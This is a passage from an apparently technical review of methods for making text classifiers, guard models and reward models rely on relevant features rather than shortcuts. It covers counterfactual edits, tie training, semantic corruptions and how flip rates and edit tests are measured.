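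Selective invariance needs the most judgement, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels encode contestable norms. They left the agnostic pairs out of training, which is a sensible way to handle disagreement. The labelling was worth the effort, since 15% of the pairs were dependent and requiring invariance everywhere would have trained the wrong behaviour on them.

None of these remedies can make a model follow only correct hints, because labelling a hint as right or wrong requires knowing the answer. Developers can instead reward correct answers during training. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study that trained models this way with hints that were right half the time, and the models still performed well when the hint was right.

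## Adding label-changing edits and tied pairs

Pairs of texts that differ slightly but have different labels can teach a classifier which differences it must not ignore. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowd workers revise about 2,500 film reviews to reverse the sentiment of each while changing as little as possible (described in Wang and Culotta, 2020, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*). Researchers call the originals and revisions together counterfactually augmented data.

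Label-changing edits can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. In the guard-model example, suppose an editor writes a harmless version of every harmful text and a harmful version of every harmless text, keeping the layout the same. Every bulleted text then has a bulleted counterpart with the opposite label, so bullets no longer predict the label. The same is true of length, politeness and any other feature the editor leaves unchanged. Label-preserving edits only counter shortcuts based on features they change.

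Wang and Culotta automated the revisions. They trained a simple classifier whose only input is which words a text contains, and took the words with the largest weights. To find which of these determine the label, they searched for texts with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from the word, with a similarity above 0.95, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". They then replaced the words that qualified with antonyms and reversed the label. For example, "free" is common in negative book reviews, so the classifier gave it a negative weight. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" in the negative review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" creates a positive copy, so "free" occurs once with each label.

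The ordinary classifier was 10 to 37 percentage points less accurate on revisions written by people than on the original test reviews. Adding the automatic copies to its training data raised accuracy on the revisions by 12 to 25 points. A list of 50 words chosen by people worked about as well as 1,700 hand-revised reviews. But the test probably favoured the automatic method, because people often reverse a review by swapping an adjective, as the method does.

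### Revisions that change too little

Results on harder tasks have been mixed. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) cites one study in which revisions didn't help sentence-pair classifiers on new kinds of data. Another study found that revisions help with question answering only if they are much cheaper to write than new examples, and a third found that the two cost about the same.

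Joshi and He's explanation is that balancing every feature the editor leaves alone also balances the relevant ones. They show this with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, the relevant features $x_r$ are normally distributed around $y\mu_r$, and the spurious features $x_s$ are normally distributed around $y\mu_s$. With unit variances, least squares on the original data gives the weights

$$w = \frac{(\mu_r, \mu_s)}{1 + \lVert\mu_r\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_s\rVert^2}$$

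so the model uses the spurious features. A complete edit reverses the label and adds $-2y\mu_r$ to the relevant features, which moves them to the average of the other class. The spurious features stay where they were, so in the combined data they are unrelated to the label and get a weight of zero. But if the edits move only some of the relevant features, the others are also unrelated to the label in the combined data and also get a weight of zero.

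Suppose $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, and the edited features account for a share $a$ of $\lVert\mu_r\rVert^2$. Joshi and He measure a model's error by the average squared gap between its score and that of an ideal model, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Solving the model gives an error of $1/6$ without revisions and

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

with them. If the edits cover a quarter of the relevant signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error without revisions. If they cover three quarters, it is 0.07. The break-even point is a half. Joshi and He put it at about 0.77, but the model as they define it doesn't yield that figure. Either way, narrow revisions can be worse than none.

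They found the same effect with real revisions. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs like MNLI. One of its first sentences describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. Someone can make "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A classifier trained only on changes of the first kind may learn to check verbs and ignore numbers. Joshi and He sorted the revisions by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half of them originals and half revisions. The table gives accuracy on test sets made up of one type of revision each:

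| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases transferred best to the other categories, probably because replaced phrases are a broad enough category to include many of them.

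The damage was smaller on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Training on examples revised by replacing words raised accuracy on all four other types of revision, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples came from the revised set, and the many ordinary examples may have kept the classifier using the other relevant features. Covering more types of revision in the SNLI training set, without changing its size, also raised accuracy on MNLI.

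Revisions can also strengthen shortcuts or create new ones. Joshi and He found that negation words and the number of words the two sentences share were both more strongly associated with the label in the revised SNLI data than in existing benchmarks. If an editor inserts "not" whenever a contradiction is needed, a classifier can learn to predict contradiction from that word alone.

### Crome: pairs for quality and pairs for ties

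A reward model's score should depend on an answer's quality and not its style, but the two often change together. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Crome, a method that adds two kinds of pairs to the training data.

For the first kind, a language model lists attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing the rest as little as possible. The better version is labelled as preferred.

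For the second kind, Crome pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question. Suppose one explanation of photosynthesis is clear and long and another is muddled and short. Both are useless as answers to a question about tax returns, so Crome labels them a tie. If the reward model still prefers the longer one, training corrects that preference without anyone having to identify length as the problem.

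Let $\Delta$ be the score of the first response minus that of the second, with the preferred response first when there is one, and let $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{preferences}} -\ln\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\text{ties}} -\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The first term falls as the better response's score rises above the other's, and the second is lowest when tied responses score the same. Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. They also discarded added pairs that an ordinary reward model already scored correctly with high confidence.

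Some of the ties made with unrelated questions are false, because instructions for making a bomb are a worse reply than a soup recipe whatever the question was. A network could also learn to give all irrelevant answers the same low score while still favouring length among relevant ones. This can't have happened completely, because the version with both kinds of pair was more accurate than one with only the quality pairs.

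These are accuracies on RewardBench for reward models that compare two responses directly, trained from Gemma-2-9B:

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

RRM is an earlier method that builds its extra pairs from responses to other questions. Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's, but Crome was slightly less accurate on ordinary chat in five of the six cases. The large gains on safety suggest that the false ties did little harm there.

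Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit in a reconstruction of reWordBench, but mostly because it was better at judging quality in general. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs written by an open model, Gemma-3-27B, Crome was 2.6 points more accurate than RRM on unedited inputs and 3.2 points more accurate on edited ones. Edits lowered Crome's accuracy by 17.3 points, only slightly less than the 17.9 points for RRM. With ordinary training, edits lowered accuracy by 20.6 points.

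A different kind of tied pair gave the best results on the edited inputs. A language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. This is closer to what the benchmark tests, but it relies on the rewrite being as good as the better answer.

When the reward models picked the best of 32 responses to a prompt, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 22%, and rated the rest as ties.

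### Tie training

A developer can also add ties to a dataset as ordinary preferences, without changing the loss. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) take two equally good responses and label one the winner at random, a method they call tie training. Including the pair twice, once with each winner, has the same effect on average.

Their experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Let the margin $m$ measure how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the first response relative to the second. An ordinary pair has the loss $-\ln\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows. A tie with both labels has the loss

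$$-\ln\sigma(m) - \ln\sigma(-m)$$

At $m=0$, each label contributes 0.69 and the total is 1.39. At $m=2$, the label that agrees with the chatbot contributes only 0.13, but the label that disagrees contributes 2.13, for a total of about 2.25. The first label pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12 and the second pushes it down with a strength of 0.88, so training moves the margin towards zero. If the two responses differ only in how much they flatter the user, the chatbot has to stop favouring flattery for the margin to reach zero.

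For small margins the loss is close to $1.39 + m^2/4$, so tie training acts like the squared consistency penalty that Wu and colleagues used for paraphrases. For large margins the loss grows roughly in proportion to $|m|$, which limits the influence of any single false tie. Unlike a consistency penalty, tie training doesn't require the two responses to be versions of the same text. Two people can write them independently, and such pairs will often differ in many irrelevant ways that nobody has listed.

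### What the theorem assumes

Moya and colleagues prove that tie training reduces reliance on spurious features in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that the chatbot's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Some of these features are causal, meaning they determine quality, and the rest are spurious, meaning they don't affect which response people truly prefer. The proof also assumes that the margins stay small enough for a straight line to approximate the slope of the loss.

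Let $\mu$ be the average difference in features between winners and losers, $\Sigma$ the matrix of average products of those differences, and $\beta$ the constant that scales the margin in DPO. Training without ties then changes the weights by

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The spurious weights in this solution are almost always nonzero if winners tend to have more of a spurious feature, or if spurious features correlate with causal ones. The formula already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

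Now let a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs be ordinary preferences and the rest ties. The solution becomes

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\big(\alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)^{-1}\mu$$

Tied responses have the same causal features, so $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ is zero except in its spurious part. Suppose there is one causal and one spurious feature, they are uncorrelated, and the average squared difference in each is 1 for ordinary pairs. If 30% of the pairs are ties, with an average squared spurious difference of 5, the spurious weight falls to

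$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3\times 5} \approx 0.32$$

of its former size. The causal weight doesn't change, because the factor of 0.7 cancels.

When causal and spurious features are correlated, the theorem further assumes that adding the ties doesn't strengthen the remaining pull towards the spurious features. Moya and colleagues don't derive this. They also assume that features and weights are bounded, and that responses in deployment don't vary much in directions that hardly varied in training. With several spurious features, the theorem limits the harm from the worst change of a given size, but a particular change could still do more harm than before the ties were added.

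### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The task was to choose the better of two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on its value but were almost perfectly correlated with it in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs.

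For the tied pairs, they chose two hotels of nearly equal value and randomly gave one the best irrelevant details and the other the worst. These ties made up 30% of the training pairs. In a second version, the tied hotels' irrelevant details tracked their small difference in value, so the details differed little.

| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
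|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ties with little contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Ties with strong contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points on test data with the correlation reversed, without lowering accuracy on data like the training set. In a separate run, making 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points. But accuracy still fell when the correlation changed, so the model probably still relied somewhat on the irrelevant details.

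The models with ties also trained on about 2,100 more pairs than the models without them. The extra data can't explain the difference between the two kinds of tie, because there were equally many of each. It could explain part of the gain over the models without ties, though a related experiment makes that unlikely. On synthetic data with the correlation reversed, a small neural network's accuracy stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

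### Finding true ties

Tied pairs are hard to identify outside an invented setting like the hotel market, because nobody knows the true value of a response. Moya and colleagues argue that the two responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality, as long as the differences in quality are small compared with the differences in spurious features. The tied hotels were themselves only nearly equal in value. In a simulation with linear models, they gave the tied pairs causal differences with a variance of 0.1 and spurious differences with a variance of 5, and tie training still worked almost as predicted. They acknowledge that how much inequality the method can tolerate is still an open question.

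The reply works for random errors, but a judge's errors may be systematic. In the simulation, the causal and spurious differences were independent. Suppose instead that a judge overrates long responses and declares a tie between a good short response and a mediocre one that is two units longer. If the good response is one unit higher in quality, the margin is zero when the model gives a unit of length half the weight of a unit of quality. Training on many such ties would preserve the preference for length.

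A careful judge can reduce this problem. If the ordinary preferences come from quick ratings, a developer could have experts check a smaller set of ties thoroughly. Tie training could then remove shortcuts that fool the quick raters, but not those that also fool the experts.

Choosing the ties well also makes a small set more useful. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, first train a model on ordinary preferences and then measure its margin on every candidate tie. A tie with a margin of zero teaches nothing, since the model is already indifferent. Assuming that the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary data, they prove that the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

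$$m \tanh(m/2)$$

A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Training on the 500 ties with the largest margins gave 92.1% accuracy on a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in testing. Accuracy was 68.4% with the largest-margin ties and 59.3% with random ones.

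The selection rule would be riskier on natural data. A large margin can mean that the model relies on a shortcut, but it can also mean that one response is better and the tie is false. Choosing the pairs with the largest margins would then select the false ties, much as searching for the most damaging edit selects edits that have changed the label. These experiments avoided the problem by constructing the ties exactly, but Moya and colleagues say that constructing reliable ties for natural preference data is still an open problem.

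### Destroying the evidence for the label

Another way to find a shortcut is to remove everything that should determine the label and check whether a classifier can still predict it. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi et al., 2022) calls such an edit a semantic corruption. In the guard-model example, a developer could replace every word with "x" but keep the bullets and line breaks. If a classifier trained on the result is right 90% of the time, it must be using the layout. For sentence pairs, the developer could delete the first sentence. The second sentence alone shouldn't reveal whether it follows from the first, so accuracy above chance points to a shortcut, such as the negation words that annotators use in contradictions.

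Puli and colleagues prove that some extra knowledge of this kind is necessary. For any learning algorithm that is given only texts and labels from one source, there are problems where it does no better than guessing on some new source, even though a classifier that ignored the shortcut would be 90% accurate on every source. This happens because two problems can produce identical training data even when the shortcut in one is the relevant feature in the other. Information about how to destroy the relevant evidence makes it possible to distinguish the two problems.

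After training a classifier on the corrupted texts $T(x)$, a developer can use it to reweight the originals. Each one gets the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid T(x))}$$

where $p(y)$ is the overall frequency of its label. In the example, a harmful text with bullets gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a harmless one gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Harmful texts with bullets make up 45% of the data and harmless ones 5%, so both groups now have a total weight of 0.25. Bullets no longer predict the label, and a new classifier trained with these weights has to rely on wording. Other methods use the first classifier differently, for example by giving extra weight to the texts it gets wrong.

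The corruption must destroy the evidence relevant to the label but keep the shortcut. If it leaves some of that evidence, as shuffling the words of a film review leaves "terrible" in the text, the weights will also discourage the classifier from using it. If it destroys the shortcut too, the first classifier can't detect the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that the reweighted data come closer to the ideal as the first classifier's predictions approach those based on the shortcut alone. They report that methods using corruptions beat ordinary training on bird photographs, chest X-rays and sentence pairs when the shortcut changed. Several did about as well without a record of the shortcut as with one.

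Reweighting also requires training data that contains exceptions to the shortcut. If every text with bullets were harmful, there would be no harmless ones to weight more heavily, and someone would have to write some.

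## Testing whether the invariance is real

A guard model that keeps its verdict when someone removes the bullet points may be judging the wording, as its developer hoped. It may also have learned to ignore bullets and nothing else, or it may have stopped responding to changes of any kind. Or the developer may have tested 20 texts and been lucky. All four guard models have a low flip rate on the edits used in training, so it takes other tests to tell them apart:

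| Classifier | Trained edits | Held-out edits | Label-changing edits | Trained edits on fresh texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the intended feature | Few flips | Few flips | Prediction changes | Few flips |
| Has learned only the trained edits | Few flips | Many flips | Prediction usually changes | Few flips |
| Insensitive | Few flips | Few flips | Prediction rarely changes | Few flips |
| Stable by chance | Few flips | Usually more flips | Either | More flips |

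Held-out edits are edit families that appear in testing but not in training, such as headings and capitals for a classifier trained on bullets.

A classifier can pass a small invariance test by luck. One that flips on 5% of texts has a 36% chance of showing no flips on 20 texts. If a developer trains ten such classifiers and keeps the most stable one, it will almost certainly show no flips on the test. The developer therefore has to test the chosen classifier again on texts that were not used to choose it.

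### Tests that demand a change

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software without looking inside it. Its invariance tests make a label-preserving edit and check whether the prediction stays the same. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to fly there shouldn't change the tweet's predicted sentiment. The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of these location tests.

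A directional test checks whether an edit moves the output in the expected direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment score more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. Neither directional nor invariance tests need labelled texts, because both only compare outputs before and after an edit.

A classifier that gives every tweet the same score would still pass the "You are lame." test, because its score never rises. Detecting this insensitivity takes an edit that should change the prediction. CheckList includes such edits for detecting duplicates among Quora question pairs. Changing a person's name in both questions should leave the prediction the same, while changing it in only one should make the questions non-duplicates. BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that changed the name in both questions and 35.1%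 of those that changed it in one, so an invariance test alone would have missed the higher failure rate.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write such edits by hand. A contrast set is a group of texts close to one test item, usually with a different label. For example, one negative review says its film fails to connect with the audience. In the edited copy, the film "creates a deep connection with the audience", a few other phrases change to match, and the label becomes positive. The experts wrote the edits without consulting a model, so that the tests wouldn't be tailored to one model's weaknesses. A classifier passes a set only if it labels the original and every edited copy correctly.

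BERT was right on 93.8% of the original film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones, but it classified both versions correctly in only 77.8% of the sets. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of sets it failed, so BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, BERT gave both the same label in nearly every set it failed. People scored about 94% on both versions. Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets can show that a classifier is wrong but not confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every text close to an original.

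*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found extreme insensitivity in a classifier fine-tuned only on unedited claims. The classifier was nearly perfect when edits preserved the value of the number in a claim, but only 5% to 13% accurate when edits reversed the label. A fair test also needs edits that change the label in both directions. On another dataset in the same paper, every edited claim was false, and the baseline classifier came out slightly ahead because it tended to answer "false".

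Comparing classifiers only by flip rate can select the worse one. In *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which cipher encrypted a file, a simple rule used only the file's size. Its prediction never changed when the bytes changed but the size stayed the same, and always changed when the size did. A much more accurate classifier changed its prediction on 76.1% of files when 16 zero bytes were added at the start.

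### One set of flips, several rates

Suppose a developer makes four edits to each of 100 texts, and 32 of the 400 edited copies get a different label from their original. The flip rate over edits is 8%. If the flips are concentrated, they affect all four copies of eight texts, and the flip rate over texts is also 8%. If they are spread out, they affect 32 texts, and the rate over texts is 32%. With independent flips it would be about 28%. In general, if $r$ is the rate over edits and each text has $k$ edits, the rate over texts $R$ satisfies

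$$r \le R \le \min(1, kr)$$

The two rates can rank classifiers in opposite orders. A classifier with 32 flips on eight texts has a higher rate over edits than one with 28 flips on 28 texts (8% against 7%), but a lower rate over texts (8% against 28%).

The upper limit also rises with the number of edits, which makes rates over texts hard to compare between studies. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested a small classifier that reads its answer options from a list. Over 24 random orders of the options, 31% of items flipped, compared with 11% after training with shuffled options. Another team reported a flip rate of 33% for unmodified models, but Khan and colleagues decline to compare the two figures because the models, tasks and flip statistics differ.

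Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts for which the classifier labels the original and every copy correctly, so both instability and error lower it. If the classifier labels all 100 originals in the example correctly and every edit preserves the label, worst-case accuracy is between 68% and 92%. A classifier that labels every text "harmless" has no flips, but its worst-case accuracy is only the share of texts that are harmless.

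### Where the flips occur

The overall flip rate can be low even when a classifier often flips on the cases that matter most. Before training, the larger LLaMA Guard tested by Pinneri and Louizos flipped on 0.25% of the responses it had confidently scored as safe, 83% of the ambiguous ones and 50% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe. If 96% of a product's responses were in the confidently safe group and 2% were in each of the others, the overall rate would be only 2.9%, even though half of the confident "unsafe" verdicts would change under paraphrasing.

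Splitting by the original score introduces a bias. Some originals get a very low safety score only because of a quirk of their wording, so their paraphrases will tend to score higher even if paraphrasing has no systematic effect. A developer can avoid this by using one version of each text to assign it to a group and then comparing the scores of two other versions.

Average accuracy also hides flips, because an edit can correct some answers while breaking others. When Tran replaced words with ones that people often confuse with them, each model's accuracy on science questions hardly changed, but about 50 of its answers did. A test of invariance therefore has to compare the model's answers before and after the edit for each text.

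Comparing two classifiers text by text also works better than comparing their totals. Suppose 20 of 100 texts flip before consistency training and 12 flip after it. Khan and colleagues use McNemar's test for paired comparisons, which uses only the texts on which the two classifiers differ. If 10 texts flip only before training and 2 flip only after, the exact p-value is 0.04. If 14 flip only before and 6 only after, it is 0.12, although the totals are the same. Several copies of one text aren't independent evidence, so Khan and colleagues also calculate their error margins by resampling whole items, not individual draws.

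### Held-out edits and reversed data

Scores on edits seen in training overestimate how invariant a classifier is to other edits. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) trained models on some kinds of behavioural test and evaluated them on others. For every task and method, scores were higher on the kinds seen in training, and improvement on those could come with losses on unseen kinds. Held-out edits should also differ substantially from the trained ones. For example, if training included removing bullets, replacing round bullets with dashes tests little more.

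Held-out edits can also expose a classifier that has become too sensitive. When *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* left approximations out of the training edits, the classifier was right on 99.2% of false claims that stayed false after editing but only 54.0% of true claims that stayed true, because it no longer accepted a number preceded by "about" as a fair restatement.

Edits test only the cues that somebody has thought to edit. To test reliance on a cue that is hard to edit, such as a writer's style, researchers can use data in which the cue's correlation with the label is reversed. The choice between ordinary and reversed test data can change which method looks best, as it did when Grunenwald and colleagues compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation.

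Reversed data alone can reward overcorrection. In the guard-model example, a classifier that treats bullets as a sign of harmlessness would be right 90% of the time after the reversal. It helps to add a third test set in which bullets are unrelated to the label:

| Rule | Association as in training | No association | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets mean harmful | 90% | 50% | 10% |
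| Bullets mean harmless | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Reads wording | 85% | 85% | 85% |

### Predictions that change while the text stays the same

Some label flips in an edit test are not caused by the edit. Servers usually classify texts in batches and add blank padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 classifiers and varied settings such as padding while keeping the text and the trained classifier fixed. Changing the amount of padding changed about 10% of the predicted labels.

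All of those changes occurred in classifiers based on GPT-2. Their padding went on the left, and they numbered positions from the left edge, so extra padding gave every real word a new position number. The BERT-based classifiers had their padding on the right and changed no labels.

Numerical precision matters as well. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. With bf16, a faster 16-bit format, it moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Label changes were concentrated where the two leading labels were nearly tied, and Kasa and colleagues prove why. If $m$ is the leading label's margin over the runner-up and $\mathrm{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, the label can't change when

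$$m > 2\,\mathrm{TV}$$

If a classifier assigns two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the margin is 0.10, and a shift of less than 0.05 in each probability won't change the predicted label.

Padding can distort an edit test because many edits change a text's length, and with it the amount of padding. Rerunning the test with the same settings won't reveal the problem, since doing so produced bit-identical scores. A better control is to score the unedited text with different amounts of padding and in different batches, then report how often its label changes. Numbering positions from the first real word removed the padding effect, as long as training numbered them the same way.

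The 10% figure probably overstates the risk for current models. Kasa and colleagues trained the 180 classifiers from scratch, and padding changed no labels in two newer pretrained models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT. But moving the classifiers from a graphics processor to 8-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor changed 0.3% of labels for BERT and an average of 5.6% for the most affected GPT-2 design, so a developer who tests on one system and deploys on another should repeat the test on the second. Kasa and colleagues also excluded 22 classifiers that did little better than guessing, because a classifier that always predicts the same label looks perfectly stable.

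### Edits that change more, or less, than intended

Valid test edits matter as much as valid training edits. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) applied ten edits to 60 Russian documents and ran several versions of an AI-text detector on each, which gave 464 document-detector pairs per edit. Shortening the documents by 24% flipped four verdicts, while lengthening them by 25% flipped 109.

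Both the shortening and lengthening edits changed more than length, so they don't establish that the detectors cope with shorter texts but not with longer ones. The program lengthened documents by repeating sentences word for word, which sharply raised a feature that measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies. In the training data, a high value of this feature was a sign of human writing, and all 109 flips were towards "human". Both edits also removed most of the paragraph breaks.

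The flip rate depends on how it is averaged. The 109 flips are 23% of the detector-document pairs, but Kirichenko's main table gives 45%, the share of detectors that flipped on each document, averaged over documents. The second figure is higher because the flips were concentrated in documents that few detectors had scored. If two detectors score one document and both flip, while 18 score another and none flip, the rate is 10% over pairs but 50% averaged over documents.

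An edit can also leave the classifier's input unchanged. Averaged the same way, removing headings flipped only 0.3% of verdicts, but in 60% of the documents the detectors received the same input with or without the edit. The verdicts on those documents could not have flipped, so they are not evidence of invariance.

Test edits should be made to the text as users submit it, before any cleaning. When the bold markers were removed from one document, all six detectors that scored it changed their verdict from AI to human, and the probability of AI fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23. The detectors' cleaning program strips markup, so the cleaned text was the same with or without the markers. But the program had also used bold type to tell headings from prose and had passed a count of bold passages to the detectors. A test that edited only the cleaned text would have missed this effect.

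### Do edit tests predict accuracy on new data?

The strongest evidence that they do is from 2022. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, made ten edited copies of each test text and measured the average share that received the most common prediction. They compared this stability with accuracy on new kinds of text for over 3,000 image and text models. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that stability accounted for, with copies made by realistic edits:

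| New data | RoBERTa | Small convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of other kinds of product | 0.96–0.97 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Sentence pairs from other genres | 0.93–0.94 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Sentence pairs from clinical notes | 0.69–0.74 | 0.08–0.21 |

The choice of edits mattered more as the data became less familiar. For RoBERTa, replacing random words worked as well as realistic edits on product reviews ($R^2$ = 0.97) but had an $R^2$ of only 0.03 on clinical notes.

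A developer would still need labels to make these predictions from an edit test, because Ng and colleagues fitted each one using the accuracy of other models on the same new data. They also made the RoBERTa models differ partly by training some of them on wrong labels. That probably lowers both stability and accuracy, so the relation between the two may be weaker among models that differ mainly in which shortcuts they use.

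Later results are more mixed. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) found that resistance to adversarial edits and performance on unfamiliar data were unrelated in one Llama 2 model, negatively related in a larger one and positively related in Mixtral.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The models' scores fell significantly on the paraphrases, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. Six models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24% with four options per question, which suggests that they always chose the same option. If so, no paraphrase could change their answers, and a flip rate would rank these six models,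 the least accurate, as the most stable. The questions all came from familiar benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence about new data.

Pinneri and Louizos's guard models offer a closer test, because the paraphrases and the accuracy benchmark came from different datasets. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest average flip rate of the six guards, 6.5%, but was right on only 49% of the benchmark. The larger LLaMA Guard had the highest flip rate, 24.7%, and was right on 75%. Flip rates did not reliably show which guard was more accurate. They were more informative about changes within a single guard, since accuracy rose in five of the six as flip rates fell.

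Accuracy on new data can also collapse for reasons that editing the wording would not reveal. Kirichenko trained a baseline only on the name of each document's source. In the median test split, it ranked every AI text above every human text, but at the usual threshold it classified every human text from an unfamiliar source as AI-written. Detecting this kind of failure requires labelled texts from a new source.
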